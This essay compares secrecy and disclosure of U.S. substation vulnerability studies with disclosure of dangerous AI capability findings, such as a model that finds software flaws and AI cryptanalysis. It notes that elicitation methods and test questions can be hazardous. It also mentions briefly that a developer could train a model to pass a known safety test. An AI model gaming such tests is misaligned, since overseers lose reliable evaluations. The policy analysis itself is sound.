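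This evidence gives some support to both sides of the grid debate. Secrecy did not stop attackers who had found a flaw on their own. Publication revealed the flaw to many others, but it also sped up the repair. Whether publication helped overall depends on how quickly users were protected compared with how quickly new attackers arrived.

For the grid, that comparison looks less favourable to publication. A software company can send one patch to millions of customers at almost no extra cost, while a utility has to build a wall or buy a transformer for each site. But the rise in attacks would probably be smaller too. Someone who exploits a software flaw can attack thousands of computers from another country, whereas a substation attacker usually has to go there and risk a long prison sentence. The software studies are good evidence that both effects exist, but they don't show how large either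 would be for substations.

### Data that would settle the question

Waiting to see whether more attacks happen won't soon show whether secrecy works, because attacks this rare would be many years apart even without it. If secrecy cut well-planned attacks from an average of one every twenty years to one every forty, the chance of twenty years without one would rise only from 37% to 61%, so twenty quiet years would be weak evidence that secrecy had worked.

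Case files would be more useful. Humpal recorded the place, target, method, motive and outcome of each incident. A researcher could use court exhibits and the search histories on seized devices to add what the attackers had read, though only for solved attacks. If restricted documents or published studies appeared often, secrecy would look more valuable. If dozens of cases showed only maps and propaganda, restricting technical papers would be hard to justify, at least as a defence against this kind of attacker.

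It would also help to know how well attackers choose. FERC, or a researcher with access to its data, could use an attacker-defender model to estimate the damage from the sites that an attacker selected, then compare it with a random choice and with the worst possible choice:

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{chosen}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{worst}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *D* is the unserved demand in each case. A score of 1 means the attacker found the worst attack, and a score near 0 means they did no better than chance. In the invented town with lines of 60, 50 and 40 MW, removing two lines leaves the town short by 60, 50 or 40 MW, depending on the pair, so a random pair causes an average shortage of 50 MW. An attacker who picks the worst pair, the 60 and the 50, scores 1. Picking the 60 and the 40 scores 0, and picking the 50 and the 40 scores −1.

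The random choice should come from sites that are about equally easy to attack, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the attacker preferred an unguarded site. FERC could publish the average score over many cases without identifying any substation. If attackers consistently scored near 0, that would suggest they didn't know which sites mattered, though it alone wouldn't prove that secrecy was the reason.

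The most direct test of whether a study helps attackers would be a controlled experiment. Researchers could randomly divide volunteers with similar training into teams and ask them to plan a simulated attack on a real network, in a secure room. Every team would have ordinary public sources, and half would also get the study whose publication was in dispute. The network's owner would then score the plans using the real data. The Naval Postgraduate School's student exercises had most of these features, but Brown and colleagues report no comparison group and no check against the owners' data. With both, the exercises could have shown how much a particular document would help an attacker before anyone decided whether to publish it.

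## Whether warning or exposure got substations protected

The argument about publishing a document concerns both how much it would help an attacker and whether publication gets the weakness fixed. Donohue believed that owners often act only under public pressure, while Boyd wanted people to report weaknesses privately. American regulators ended up trying both approaches with electric substations. They spent much of 2013 warning utilities privately. Then, in early 2014, the press reported a serious attack on a substation and, five weeks later, the main result of a secret federal study of which substations mattered most.

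The private warnings probably did some good, though outsiders can't tell how much. About a month after the attack became widely known, FERC ordered mandatory security rules. The story about the study came out too late to have prompted that order, and there is little sign that it changed the rules later.

### Thirty years of general warnings

Utilities didn't need a secret study to know that substations were vulnerable. Government reports had discussed the danger since 1981. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment publicly concluded that losing a few substations at once could cause a serious blackout.

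The industry's response was voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, updated in 2015, reports that NERC suggested 35 security measures to utilities in 2002, 55 in 2005 and 77 in October 2013, but even the 2013 guidance let each company decide how much risk to accept. NERC had mandatory standards for protecting critical infrastructure from 2008, but they dealt mainly with computer security. Before 2014, owners seem to have concentrated on vandals and copper thieves, who struck often and caused damage that was easy to price.

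The general danger had been public for more than thirty years, and no federal rule required utilities to protect substations from attack. This counts against the view that publishing a weakness is enough to get it fixed. But a report that only specialists read puts little pressure on anyone, so these years are a poor test of what wide publicity can do.

### Closed briefings

In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, told his staff to identify the country's most critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. They gave him a half-hour presentation on 20 March and answered his follow-up questions in a second one on 12 April.

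Four days later, attackers with guns disabled the Metcalf substation in California, which belongs to the utility PG&E. They knocked out 17 transformers and the repairs took 27 days, according to Fox News' *Democratic senators mull stronger regs on US power grid*. Grid operators rerouted power and nobody lost electricity. Partly for that reason, many people didn't hear about the attack for months, as Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska later pointed out. FERC's *First Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, written for a Senate committee in 2014, confirms that the study came before the attack, so the attack didn't prompt it.

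Wellinghoff wanted to show the results to the companies that owned the substations. On 5 April Joseph McClelland, the head of FERC's infrastructure security office, warned him that the study could count as CEII and suggested showing outsiders generic simulations instead. Wellinghoff rejected the generic simulations but agreed to treat the material as CEII.

On 10 June he briefed the chief executives of investor-owned utilities, who had to sign nondisclosure agreements to enter the room, according to the *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Briefings for industry, federal officials and congressional staff continued until October. FERC collected 106 signed agreements, 103 from people in the industry.

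FERC shared its warnings privately with the utilities, which could pay for physical protection. Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting chairman, thought this had worked. She wrote to a group of senators on 11 February 2014, in reply to them, that FERC had briefed the heads of utilities and grid operators that together served nearly three-quarters of the population. It was also helping to run a 13-city campaign for utilities and police. She believed that explaining to utilities "why and where" they should improve their security had brought changes faster and more confidentially than regulation could have, and that the measures suited each site better than a general rule would have.

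LaFleur was in a good position to know, but she gave no figures and was defending her own agency's approach. The four U.S. Senate Democrats were less sure. After meeting industry and government officials around the end of January, they accepted that voluntary measures had brought progress, but wrote that "we simply do not know" whether substantial numbers of utilities had still done too little. Their concern was justified, because the people who give a private warning may be able to see whether it worked, but outsiders have to rely on their account.

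The evidence from individual companies is mixed. Dominion, a large Virginia utility, reportedly began improving its substation security in 2013, which fits LaFleur's account. PG&E, whose own equipment had been attacked, announced a three-year, $100 million security plan in February 2014, ten months after the attack and the same month it became national news. That August, thieves broke into the Metcalf substation and stole construction equipment after PG&E's security staff mishandled alarms from the fence. An internal memo from the same year, which leaked to the press, said that "little has changed" in the security division's ability to get improvements made. At PG&E, an attack, national publicity and a large budget had not made the substation secure within sixteen months.

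### From the headlines to an order

The order of events in early 2014 matters a good deal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2013 | Attackers disable the Metcalf substation |
| June to October 2013 | FERC briefs industry and officials on the study |
| 5 February 2014 | The Wall Street Journal brings the attack to wide attention |
| 7 February | Four senators ask FERC and NERC whether the grid needs physical security standards |
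| 11 February | LaFleur tells them that FERC staff will look into it |
| 7 March | FERC orders NERC to write a standard within 90 days |
| 13 March | The Journal reports the main result of FERC's study |
| 20 November | FERC approves the standard in Order 802 |
| December 2015 | Congress strengthens the protection of CEII |

FERC relied on persuasion for the 295 days between the attack and the Journal's first story, then ordered a mandatory standard 30 days after the story ran. The law firm Van Ness Feldman told its clients at the time that the senators had begun asking questions in response to press interviews about Metcalf that Wellinghoff gave in February, after he had left office. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Approves NERC Physical Security Standard* (2014) attributed the fast timetable to concern in Congress. In a release from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2014), the senators linked the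 order to their letter.

This is decent evidence that publicity about the attack produced the rule, though slightly weaker than the dates suggest. The senators had met officials the week before the Journal's story, so some of them were already interested. Journalists were already asking questions too, since FERC received FOIA requests for the study in late January. The attack itself may also have changed minds gradually, so FERC might have ordered a standard later in 2014 without any headlines. That order would have met some resistance, because the head of NERC initially opposed mandatory rules as too inflexible for such a varied grid.

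Only the Journal's second story tests whether publishing an analysis helps. It reported that the loss of nine key substations could black out the whole country. It appeared six days after FERC's order, so the published result can't have caused the order, though the prospect of publication might have played some part. In February, FERC, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security held a conference call because they feared that an article about the study was coming. On 6 March, the day before the order, the Journal's reporter called FERC to say that she had an internal email and planned to quote it. Her call probably came too late to matter, because LaFleur had promised more than three weeks earlier to consider a standard.

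The study may have influenced the order through a briefing that FERC staff gave LaFleur in late February, about a week before the order. If the briefing helped persuade her, restricted sharing was enough. The case therefore supports telling the public that a problem exists and giving the detailed analysis to the people who have to deal with it, but offers much less support for publishing the analysis.

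### What the second story added

The final standard was weaker in one important respect than the one FERC ordered in March, though one might expect it to be tougher if the nine-substation story had increased the pressure on utilities. The March order had called for a way for FERC to add substations to an owner's list of critical sites, or remove them. In *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the text of Order 802, FERC gave up that power and said it would rely on audits instead. It did tighten the standard elsewhere. The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", and FERC told NERC to delete or clarify "widespread", a term that might have let owners leave critical sites off their lists. But that change brought the text back into line with the March order, so it isn't evidence that the leak raised FERC's ambitions.

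The leak had a clearer effect on secrecy. Murkowski and the chairwoman of the Senate energy committee, Mary Landrieu, asked for an investigation. In *Grid Security*, a speech to the Senate, Murkowski (2014) said such a disclosure should be illegal if it wasn't already. The 2015 law then exempted this kind of information from FOIA. Even here the leak was only part of the cause, because LaFleur had asked Congress for an exemption in her February letter, a month before the story.

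This is discouraging for anyone who would leak a study to force repairs. The utilities already faced a new rule, and the most visible response to the leak was an effort to prevent more leaks.

### The inspector general's findings

The Energy Department's inspector general, whose oversight includes FERC, published *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* in January 2015. The review does not identify the Journal's source, but it calls FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had labelled versions of the study inconsistently. Someone had taken parts of it out of the building on a personal laptop and a portable device without permission. Some federal officials and congressional staff had seen the material without signing anything, though FERC later said only one signature per agency was needed.

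FERC had also gone nearly a year without a formal review of whether the study should be classified. Its own staff raised the question in July 2013, and Energy Department officials raised it again in October. In April 2014 the inspector general warned that the study should have been classified, as Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) reported. FERC asked for a review that July. The inspector general had relied on two Energy Department experts, who changed their minds after FERC supplied more information. In August the department ruled that the study was unclassified.

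Officials at FERC and both departments did not want to classify it because they feared they could then no longer share it with utilities, many of whose executives would need security clearances. The DOE Office of Inspector General replied that the government already had a programme for clearing people in private companies. Classifying it and using that programme would have been safer than what FERC did, but the officials' fear was reasonable, because classification had kept the National Research Council's report on the same subject from most of its intended readers for five years.

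The inspector general also found that people who had left the government, or had never worked for it, apparently faced no penalty for disclosing sensitive but unclassified information. FERC could ask a former chairman to be discreet, but it had no obvious way to compel him.

### Highly unlikely assumptions

The Energy Department's classification reviewers also doubted the study's results, concluding that it relied on "highly unlikely assumptions". It assumed that power stations were running at full capacity, that every relevant safety system failed, and that nobody could restore the lost substations. Even under those assumptions, the reviewers thought the grid would break up into separate islands that still had power, and the stated consequences would not follow.

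FERC's staff described the same study in very different ways. In 2013 they presented it to officials and industry as showing potentially devastating effects. One senior official wrote that it "approximates and optimizes attacks", which makes it sound much like an interdiction study. In 2014, when they asked the department for a ruling, they called the scenarios "hypothetical". The inspector general observed that the staff had, intentionally or not, discredited their own work.

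A worst-case study can rest on unlikely assumptions and still be sound, as long as nobody mistakes its upper limit for a forecast. Problems start when people repeat the number without the assumptions. The Journal also quoted an email that FERC's head of external affairs had written to prepare Wellinghoff for a White House meeting. He wrote the email without having seen the study, and FERC told the Senate that he had based it on Wellinghoff's own message about Metcalf.

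The reviewers' verdict also deserves some caution, because they relied partly on what FERC told them when FERC had good reason to play the study down. The Congressional Research Service noted their objections but added that most analysts still thought severe regional blackouts, if not national ones, were technically possible under certain conditions. The nine-substation claim was probably exaggerated, but the underlying weakness seems to have been real.

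Outsiders can't settle the matter because the study is still secret. When Wang and Rong published a doubtful result about the grid, Hines and colleagues could test the idea and publish a correction. But the public learned about this study's assumptions more than ten months after the story, from a report on how FERC handled documents. FERC could have corrected the alarming claim on the day of the story by describing those assumptions in a paragraph, without naming any substations or helping an attacker.

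### Wellinghoff and LaFleur

Wellinghoff told the inspector general that the study was unclassified because it came from public sources. He said he had commissioned it to check two earlier government reports, and had always meant to give the results to industry so that companies could improve their security. He denied releasing specific information, but acknowledged discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist. He also said nobody had told him the material might be classified. The inspector general thought emails from the time supported the staff's account rather than his, but couldn't fully resolve the dispute because some of Wellinghoff's emails were missing.

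LaFleur objected both to how Wellinghoff had shared the study and to its publication. She told Kuckro (2015), in *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*, that FERC should have consulted the Energy Department and Homeland Security before sharing it. In Senate testimony she accepted that general discussion of grid security might be useful, but said publishing sensitive details "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility" and gives attackers a road map.

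Wellinghoff's point about public sources is weak, because combining public facts can produce a sensitive study. His point about the briefings is stronger, because owners needed to know which of their substations were critical and would not have learned that from generic simulations.

LaFleur was right about the study, but "road map" is too strong for what the Journal printed. The newspaper gave the number of substations and how they were divided among the country's three main grids, but it didn't name any of the substations. At least one extremist turned the claim into a slogan, but attackers couldn't use it to locate the substations. If the Energy Department's reviewers were right, attackers who believed the claim would also have misjudged the likely result.

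### What the standard changed

The new standard, CIP-014, requires owners of large substations to identify which ones could destabilise the grid if lost. An independent reviewer checks the list. The owner must then assess the threats to each critical site, write a security plan and carry it out. A reviewer also checks the assessment and the plan. If another company controls a critical site, the owner must notify that company. Everyone involved must keep the details confidential.

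Companies had to start complying in October 2015, and the last deadlines passed in November 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*, by February 2018 NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical substations and over 30% of those that had examined their substations and found none critical. It had found no major failures. Of 19 cases of noncompliance, eight posed a minimal or moderate risk, and two of those eight led to fines. NERC was still reviewing the other eleven.

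The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that transmits power, nearly tripled its spending on physical security between 2013 and 2017. One large utility increased its security staff from 47 to 63, although that included people working on computer security. Several companies gave security managers more senior positions, and some began to consider security when designing new substations.

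The Congressional Research Service thought the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, at least by the standard's own objectives. It could not tell whether the standard or the shock of the Metcalf attack had caused the improvement. It also could not measure how much security had improved, because NERC kept no central record of what companies had built and did not publish its detailed audit findings.

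The standard solved a funding problem that neither private warnings nor publicity could solve alone. A security manager who believed FERC's briefing still had to persuade the company's board to spend money on protection, and then persuade state or federal regulators to let customers pay for it through their bills. Both are hard to do for an attack that may never happen, but a legal requirement makes them easier. This suggests that before 2014 many owners were held back more by the difficulty of funding protection than by a lack of information about the danger.

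A coming rule can also delay protection. After Metcalf, Florida Power and Light identified several possible improvements and made some of them, but put off others until it could compare them with the new requirements. Publicity about one attack can lead to protection against only that kind of attack. John Norris, a FERC commissioner, supported the March order but warned against a futile attempt to guard thousands of sites, according to Inside Energy & Environment, a law firm's blog. He preferred a more flexible grid that could cope with many kinds of disruption.

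### One substation at a time

Under CIP-014, owners assess whether the loss of a particular substation could destabilise the grid, whereas FERC's study had examined the failure of several at once. Critics objected that a substation might matter only in combination with others, so an owner could follow the standard and still leave it unprotected. FERC answered that protecting the individually critical sites would necessarily protect them against simultaneous attacks too, but that it might reconsider once the industry had more experience. FERC (2020) was still addressing a complaint that raised the same objection.

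The invented town, which needs 100 MW and has lines of 60, 50 and 40 MW, illustrates the critics' point. Losing the 60 MW line alone leaves the town 10 MW short, but losing either of the others alone causes no shortage. A test of single losses would therefore mark only the 60 MW line as critical. FERC is right that hardening that line keeps it safe in any attack, but an attacker could still remove the other two and leave the town 40 MW short.

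FERC had a sensible reason to start with the most important sites, since companies were new to the rule and had limited money. But the standard left out information about combinations of sites, which was the main thing the secret study could have contributed. This is another reason to think the attack and its publicity shaped the rule more than the analysis did.

FERC could measure the standard's effect by rerunning the 2013 study with more realistic assumptions, once with the defences that existed then and once with those that utilities have built since. It could publish the percentage change in unserved demand and keep the substations' names, the defences and the scenarios secret. Brown and colleagues published a similar comparison for their test network. The public would learn far more about whether substations are protected from such a figure for the real grid than from a count of audits.

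## How AI capability findings differ from grid findings

The substation record supports telling the public that a weakness exists and giving the detailed analysis only to the people who have to fix it. Whether AI developers should do the same depends on why this approach suits the grid. Two general accounts address when disclosure makes people safer, one by a lawyer who compared computers with physical defences and one by two researchers who study AI governance.

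### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy counsellor to the Clinton administration, sorted disclosures in a 2004 article by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. He started from two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the article.

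| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The parts of a grid study fall into different categories. The location of a roadside substation is public domain, an interdiction algorithm is closest to open source, and the position of a hidden guard is military. A ranked list of critical substations helps both the substations' owners and potential attackers a lot, so it belongs under information sharing, which is roughly what FERC's rules provide.

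In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire illustrates the military view with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it or hears about it will walk round it next time. Secrecy becomes less effective when there are many attacks, when attackers learn from each one, and when they tell each other what they learned. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire says that computer security often involves all three.

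By that test, secrecy suits substations better than software, because a hacker can probe a firewall repeatedly, while a person attacking a substation risks prison every time. A publicly available AI model is more like the firewall, since any customer can keep trying to get around its safeguards and post what worked. Outsiders can't do this to an unreleased model, so secrets about it will probably last longer.

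When Swire posted his article to a mailing list for security professionals, some of them disliked it. Aitel (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, said that analogies between the physical world and information don't work at all. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone hacks them. Swire correctly replied that some physical situations have the same features as computer security. Aitel's example still matters for AI, because a developer may never learn that its model helped with a crime, whereas a utility knows when someone has shot its transformer.

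Barry Fitzgerald, replying on the same list, objected that open-source advocates demand openness only about programs that people have received, and that someone who never distributes a program they wrote owes nobody an explanation. This distinction between released and unreleased software is useful for AI, but Fitzgerald was defending users' right to modify their software, and an unreleased model could still endanger people who never use it.

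### Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text-writing program GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics defended their positions with ideas from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought relying on those ideas was a mistake, because the usual argument for publishing software flaws depends on facts about software.

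Publishing a finding gives attackers little help if they would have discovered it anyway or learned it from each other, or if they can't understand or apply it. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves.

Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it as a result, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to deploy. Software flaws are usually easy to fix, since a company can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems that had no complete remedy except replacing them, building by building. Substations are much more like locks than software in how hard they are to fix.

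Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned that way, they would all publish. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Its main concern is AI that imitates people. When it was written, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The argument is good, but it concerns research papers, which can teach a reader to build something, whereas a test result usually teaches much less. The paper's framework also leaves out every benefit of publishing except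 security, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish.

### Norms from other fields

Later writers disagree about which field AI should copy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, favour computer security. They accept that hiding a system can make it harder to attack, but say that decades of experience show the danger of relying on this, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. They admit that AI differs in some ways. It is often unclear whom a researcher should warn about a flaw in a model, and publishing the measure used to judge a system can help people game it. For example, a developer who knows the questions in a safety test can train a model to pass it.

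Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, argues that good practice in computer security can be bad practice in biosecurity. For example, a security researcher might give a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then explain publicly how to find more like it, which Kaufman thinks would be wrong in biosecurity. He had worked in biosecurity for only about a year, and had learned what he knew of computer security while doing other software engineering.

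AI is most often compared with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this comparison. Critics object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and involves many private developers. Hatz answers that a precedent can be informative even when it doesn't fit, since it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy nuclear rules. The reviewed works also draw different lessons about secrecy. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even from an AI project guarded like Los Alamos, while Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy about fission had limited or ambiguous success at best.

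*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that the key difference is how fast the technology spreads. Fission needs rare materials, but anyone can copy a model cheaply once someone releases its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The physicists in the Nth Country experiment designed a workable bomb but had no way to get the material for one. Someone who downloads a dangerous model may face no such obstacle, at least if the harm is digital.

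### Six differences

A ranked list of critical substations is the grid finding that people most want to keep secret, so it makes the fairest comparison with an AI test result.

| Feature | Ranked list of substations | Result of a dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | Often years | Short if a filter on the developer's own servers is enough; no recall once the weights are public |
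| Defenders | A limited number of known owners | Known companies for some software flaws, potentially everyone for a disease |
| Subject | Fixed sites | A tool that works anywhere |
| Independent discovery | Hard without good data | Likely once rivals build similar models |
| Discloser's interest | Owners mostly gain by understating | Developers can gain either way |
| Outside checks | Possible for approved applicants | Possible if the model is available, otherwise by invitation |

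For AI, "repair" can mean changing the model or changing whatever the model threatens. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies for people who report flaws, found that 82% of the companies had no policy specific to AI. It also questions how anyone would "patch" a model by retraining it.

The grid's defenders are easier to reach than AI's. FERC could invite utility executives to a meeting and require them to sign a document, and later it could order their companies to act. Swire thought disclosure was most useful where nobody can convene the defenders or order them to act, which is the case for much of AI.

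A list of substations becomes less useful to attackers as owners harden the sites on it, and it covers only one country's grid. A dangerous AI capability can be used in any country, and hardening particular sites doesn't make it obsolete. But a test result showing that capability doesn't include a target, so publishing it does less immediate damage than publishing the list would.

AI advances so fast that independent discovery makes long secrecy unrealistic. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of a British government institute's expert-level hacking exercises, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). No model could solve any a year earlier. A developer with a lead like this can expect rivals to catch up, probably long before a utility could rebuild its substations.

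Swire's later work separated the security motive for disclosure from the competitive one, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Motives also affect how grid findings are described. FERC's staff called the same study devastating when they wanted utilities to act and hypothetical when they wanted to avoid classification. But an AI developer has more to sell, since a frightening result advertises a powerful product and a reassuring one may avoid delays and regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but he runs a competitor and had his own reasons to say so.

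Outsiders could settle such disputes if they could repeat the tests, which is harder than repeating a calculation about a grid. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers elicited it poorly. Full transcripts would help show which, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that they might also reveal hazardous information.

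### Withholding a result and withholding a model

The biggest difference is that the list of substations is itself dangerous, because anyone who has it can use it. An AI test result only describes a dangerous model, and an attacker who reads that a model is good at hacking still needs the model.

The case for secrecy is much weaker than for a grid study if the model is on sale or its weights are public, because anyone can use the model and discover what it can do. Secrecy might still stop a few attackers who wouldn't have thought to try, as Boyd would point out, but it also leaves defenders unaware of what attackers may already have.

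Elicitation methods are an exception. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. If a tester finds a way to make a public model far better at a harmful task, publishing the method gives every user a new means of causing harm, much as publishing the list of substations would.

If the model is unreleased, the result may reveal mainly that something is possible, which General Groves considered the big secret of the atomic bomb. A recent episode in mathematics suggests that such news still makes rivals act. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two famous open problems. It set its agents to work and by 5 September had a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes. Altman explained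 in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026): "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour was only one cause. OpenAI also credited a big improvement in its own model, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, whose work was the subject of the rumours, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. Buckmaster alleges that the news led OpenAI to focus on a neglected version of the question. If so, a hint about where to look helped more than knowing that someone had succeeded.

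Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works out what this does to safety warnings. In his model a laboratory finds proof of a danger and decides whether to warn the public. The warning helps defenders, but a rival may read it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The rival's gain from speeding up after a warning is

$$v - c - h$$

where *v* is the commercial value of catching up, *c* is the cost of hurrying and *h* is the extra risk now that the danger is certain. In Ding's numerical example *c* and *h* are both 3, and *v* is 10 if the laboratory is advanced and 0 if it isn't. The rival therefore gains 4 or loses 6, and it pays to speed up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced exceeds 60%.

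Of the laboratories that find such a danger, 70% are advanced, so if they all published, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they stay silent more often. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced laboratories issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory then falls to exactly 60%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

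Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but is invisible to the rival. Some advanced laboratories switch to it, and the rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as it was without the channel.

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the confidential channel never leaks and that every warning is true, so it can't account for exaggerated warnings. It does identify a benefit of restricted sharing, which is that it can avoid setting off a race among developers to build more dangerous systems. This benefit didn't arise in the grid debate because publishing one utility's weaknesses doesn't start such a race among other utilities.

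### Three kinds of AI finding

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model is very good at discovering software flaws. The best policy is probably to say so, keep the model from the public for a while, and let defenders use it. Each flaw can stay secret until the software's maker has a patch.

Mosk's study of the companies that got early access to Mythos gives this some support. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies that had no access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change, which suggests that the extra flaws were mostly ones attackers hadn't found. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose the companies and Mosk can't see whether users installed the patches.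 The policy also leaves companies without access to defend themselves with weaker tools.

Biological findings are harder to disclose safely. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, there may be no fix to wait for before publishing, because some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. The developer can still add safeguards to the model or decide not to release it. It can then publish the general result, which lets people judge whether those safeguards are adequate, but the details of what the model got right may never become safe to publish.

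The questions used to test an AI model can themselves be dangerous. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threat disclosure* (2025) proposes that developers invite biologists who privately know of a possible threat to test new models in a secure setting. This seems sensible, although outsiders would have to trust both the biologist and the developer about what happened in the tests. If the model's weights are already public, nobody can repair the model, and a warning that alerts health authorities would also show attackers which model to download.

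In cryptography, the finding can itself be a method of attack. Once a model has produced a way to break a code, anyone who has the method can use it without the model, so keeping the model private no longer helps. Experts can also check the mathematics directly, which makes the finding much harder to exaggerate.

The right policy then depends on whether anyone uses the code. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that was fairly far along in standardization. The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work by a factor of about 18 quintillion. However, HAWK was not in use and the attack was still impractical. Publishing it in full was clearly right, since it gave attackers nothing to break and warned the people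 deciding whether to adopt the scheme.

If the same attack worked on a code that banks already used, publishing the method would be much more like publishing the list of substations. Replacing the code could take years, and patching one company's software wouldn't protect the others. The developer could tell the banks to switch without explaining how the attack works, but even then, other people with capable models would know where to look.

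## What AI developers have recently published and held back

OpenAI released its text-writing program GPT-2 in stages during 2019. It began with a small version in February and ended with the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By 2026 developers were making similar decisions about models that could break into computer networks or weaken encryption. They often published a summary of a finding, gave the details to people who could act on them, and kept the most dangerous part secret, at least for a while.

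### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a group that includes Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, rather than putting the model on general sale.

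Anthropic expected other models to gain the same abilities soon and wanted the owners of important software to fix it first. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview but published a system card describing it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the card is 244 pages long and is the first Anthropic has published for a model it was not selling.

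In a technical post on the same day, Anthropic described only a few of the flaws because, it said, more than 99% of them were still unpatched. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text of a report on the flaw. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April.

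The model proposes a candidate flaw, people check whether it is real, and the software's maintainers hear about it privately. The industry's usual rule, which Anthropic follows, is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within those 90 days. Like the CEII rules, this restricts sharing, but it also sets a deadline for publication, which the CEII rules never did.

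Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and the deadline of a few months may not give them enough time to deal with a large batch of reports. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* cites 23,019 candidate flaws from Anthropic's public dashboard, though candidates are unconfirmed and the count includes some from Anthropic's other models. The delay also makes it hard to check the company's claims, because outsiders see the totals long before they see most of the flaws.

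Mosk's study of the companies with early access is the best evidence that the decision helped defenders, but their head start was probably short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. Models with public weights are further behind, but AISI found they had closed some of the six-to-ten-month gap it measured in 2025. It did not predict whether they would match the latest advance as quickly. Still, a few months is useful to companies that can release a patch in weeks.

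### Publishing attacks on codes

Anthropic's cryptography results from July 2026 were easier to publish. According to Anthropic, in June it showed its attack on HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in use, to the scheme's designers. It also gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. It then announced the attack on the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency, when it released its results.

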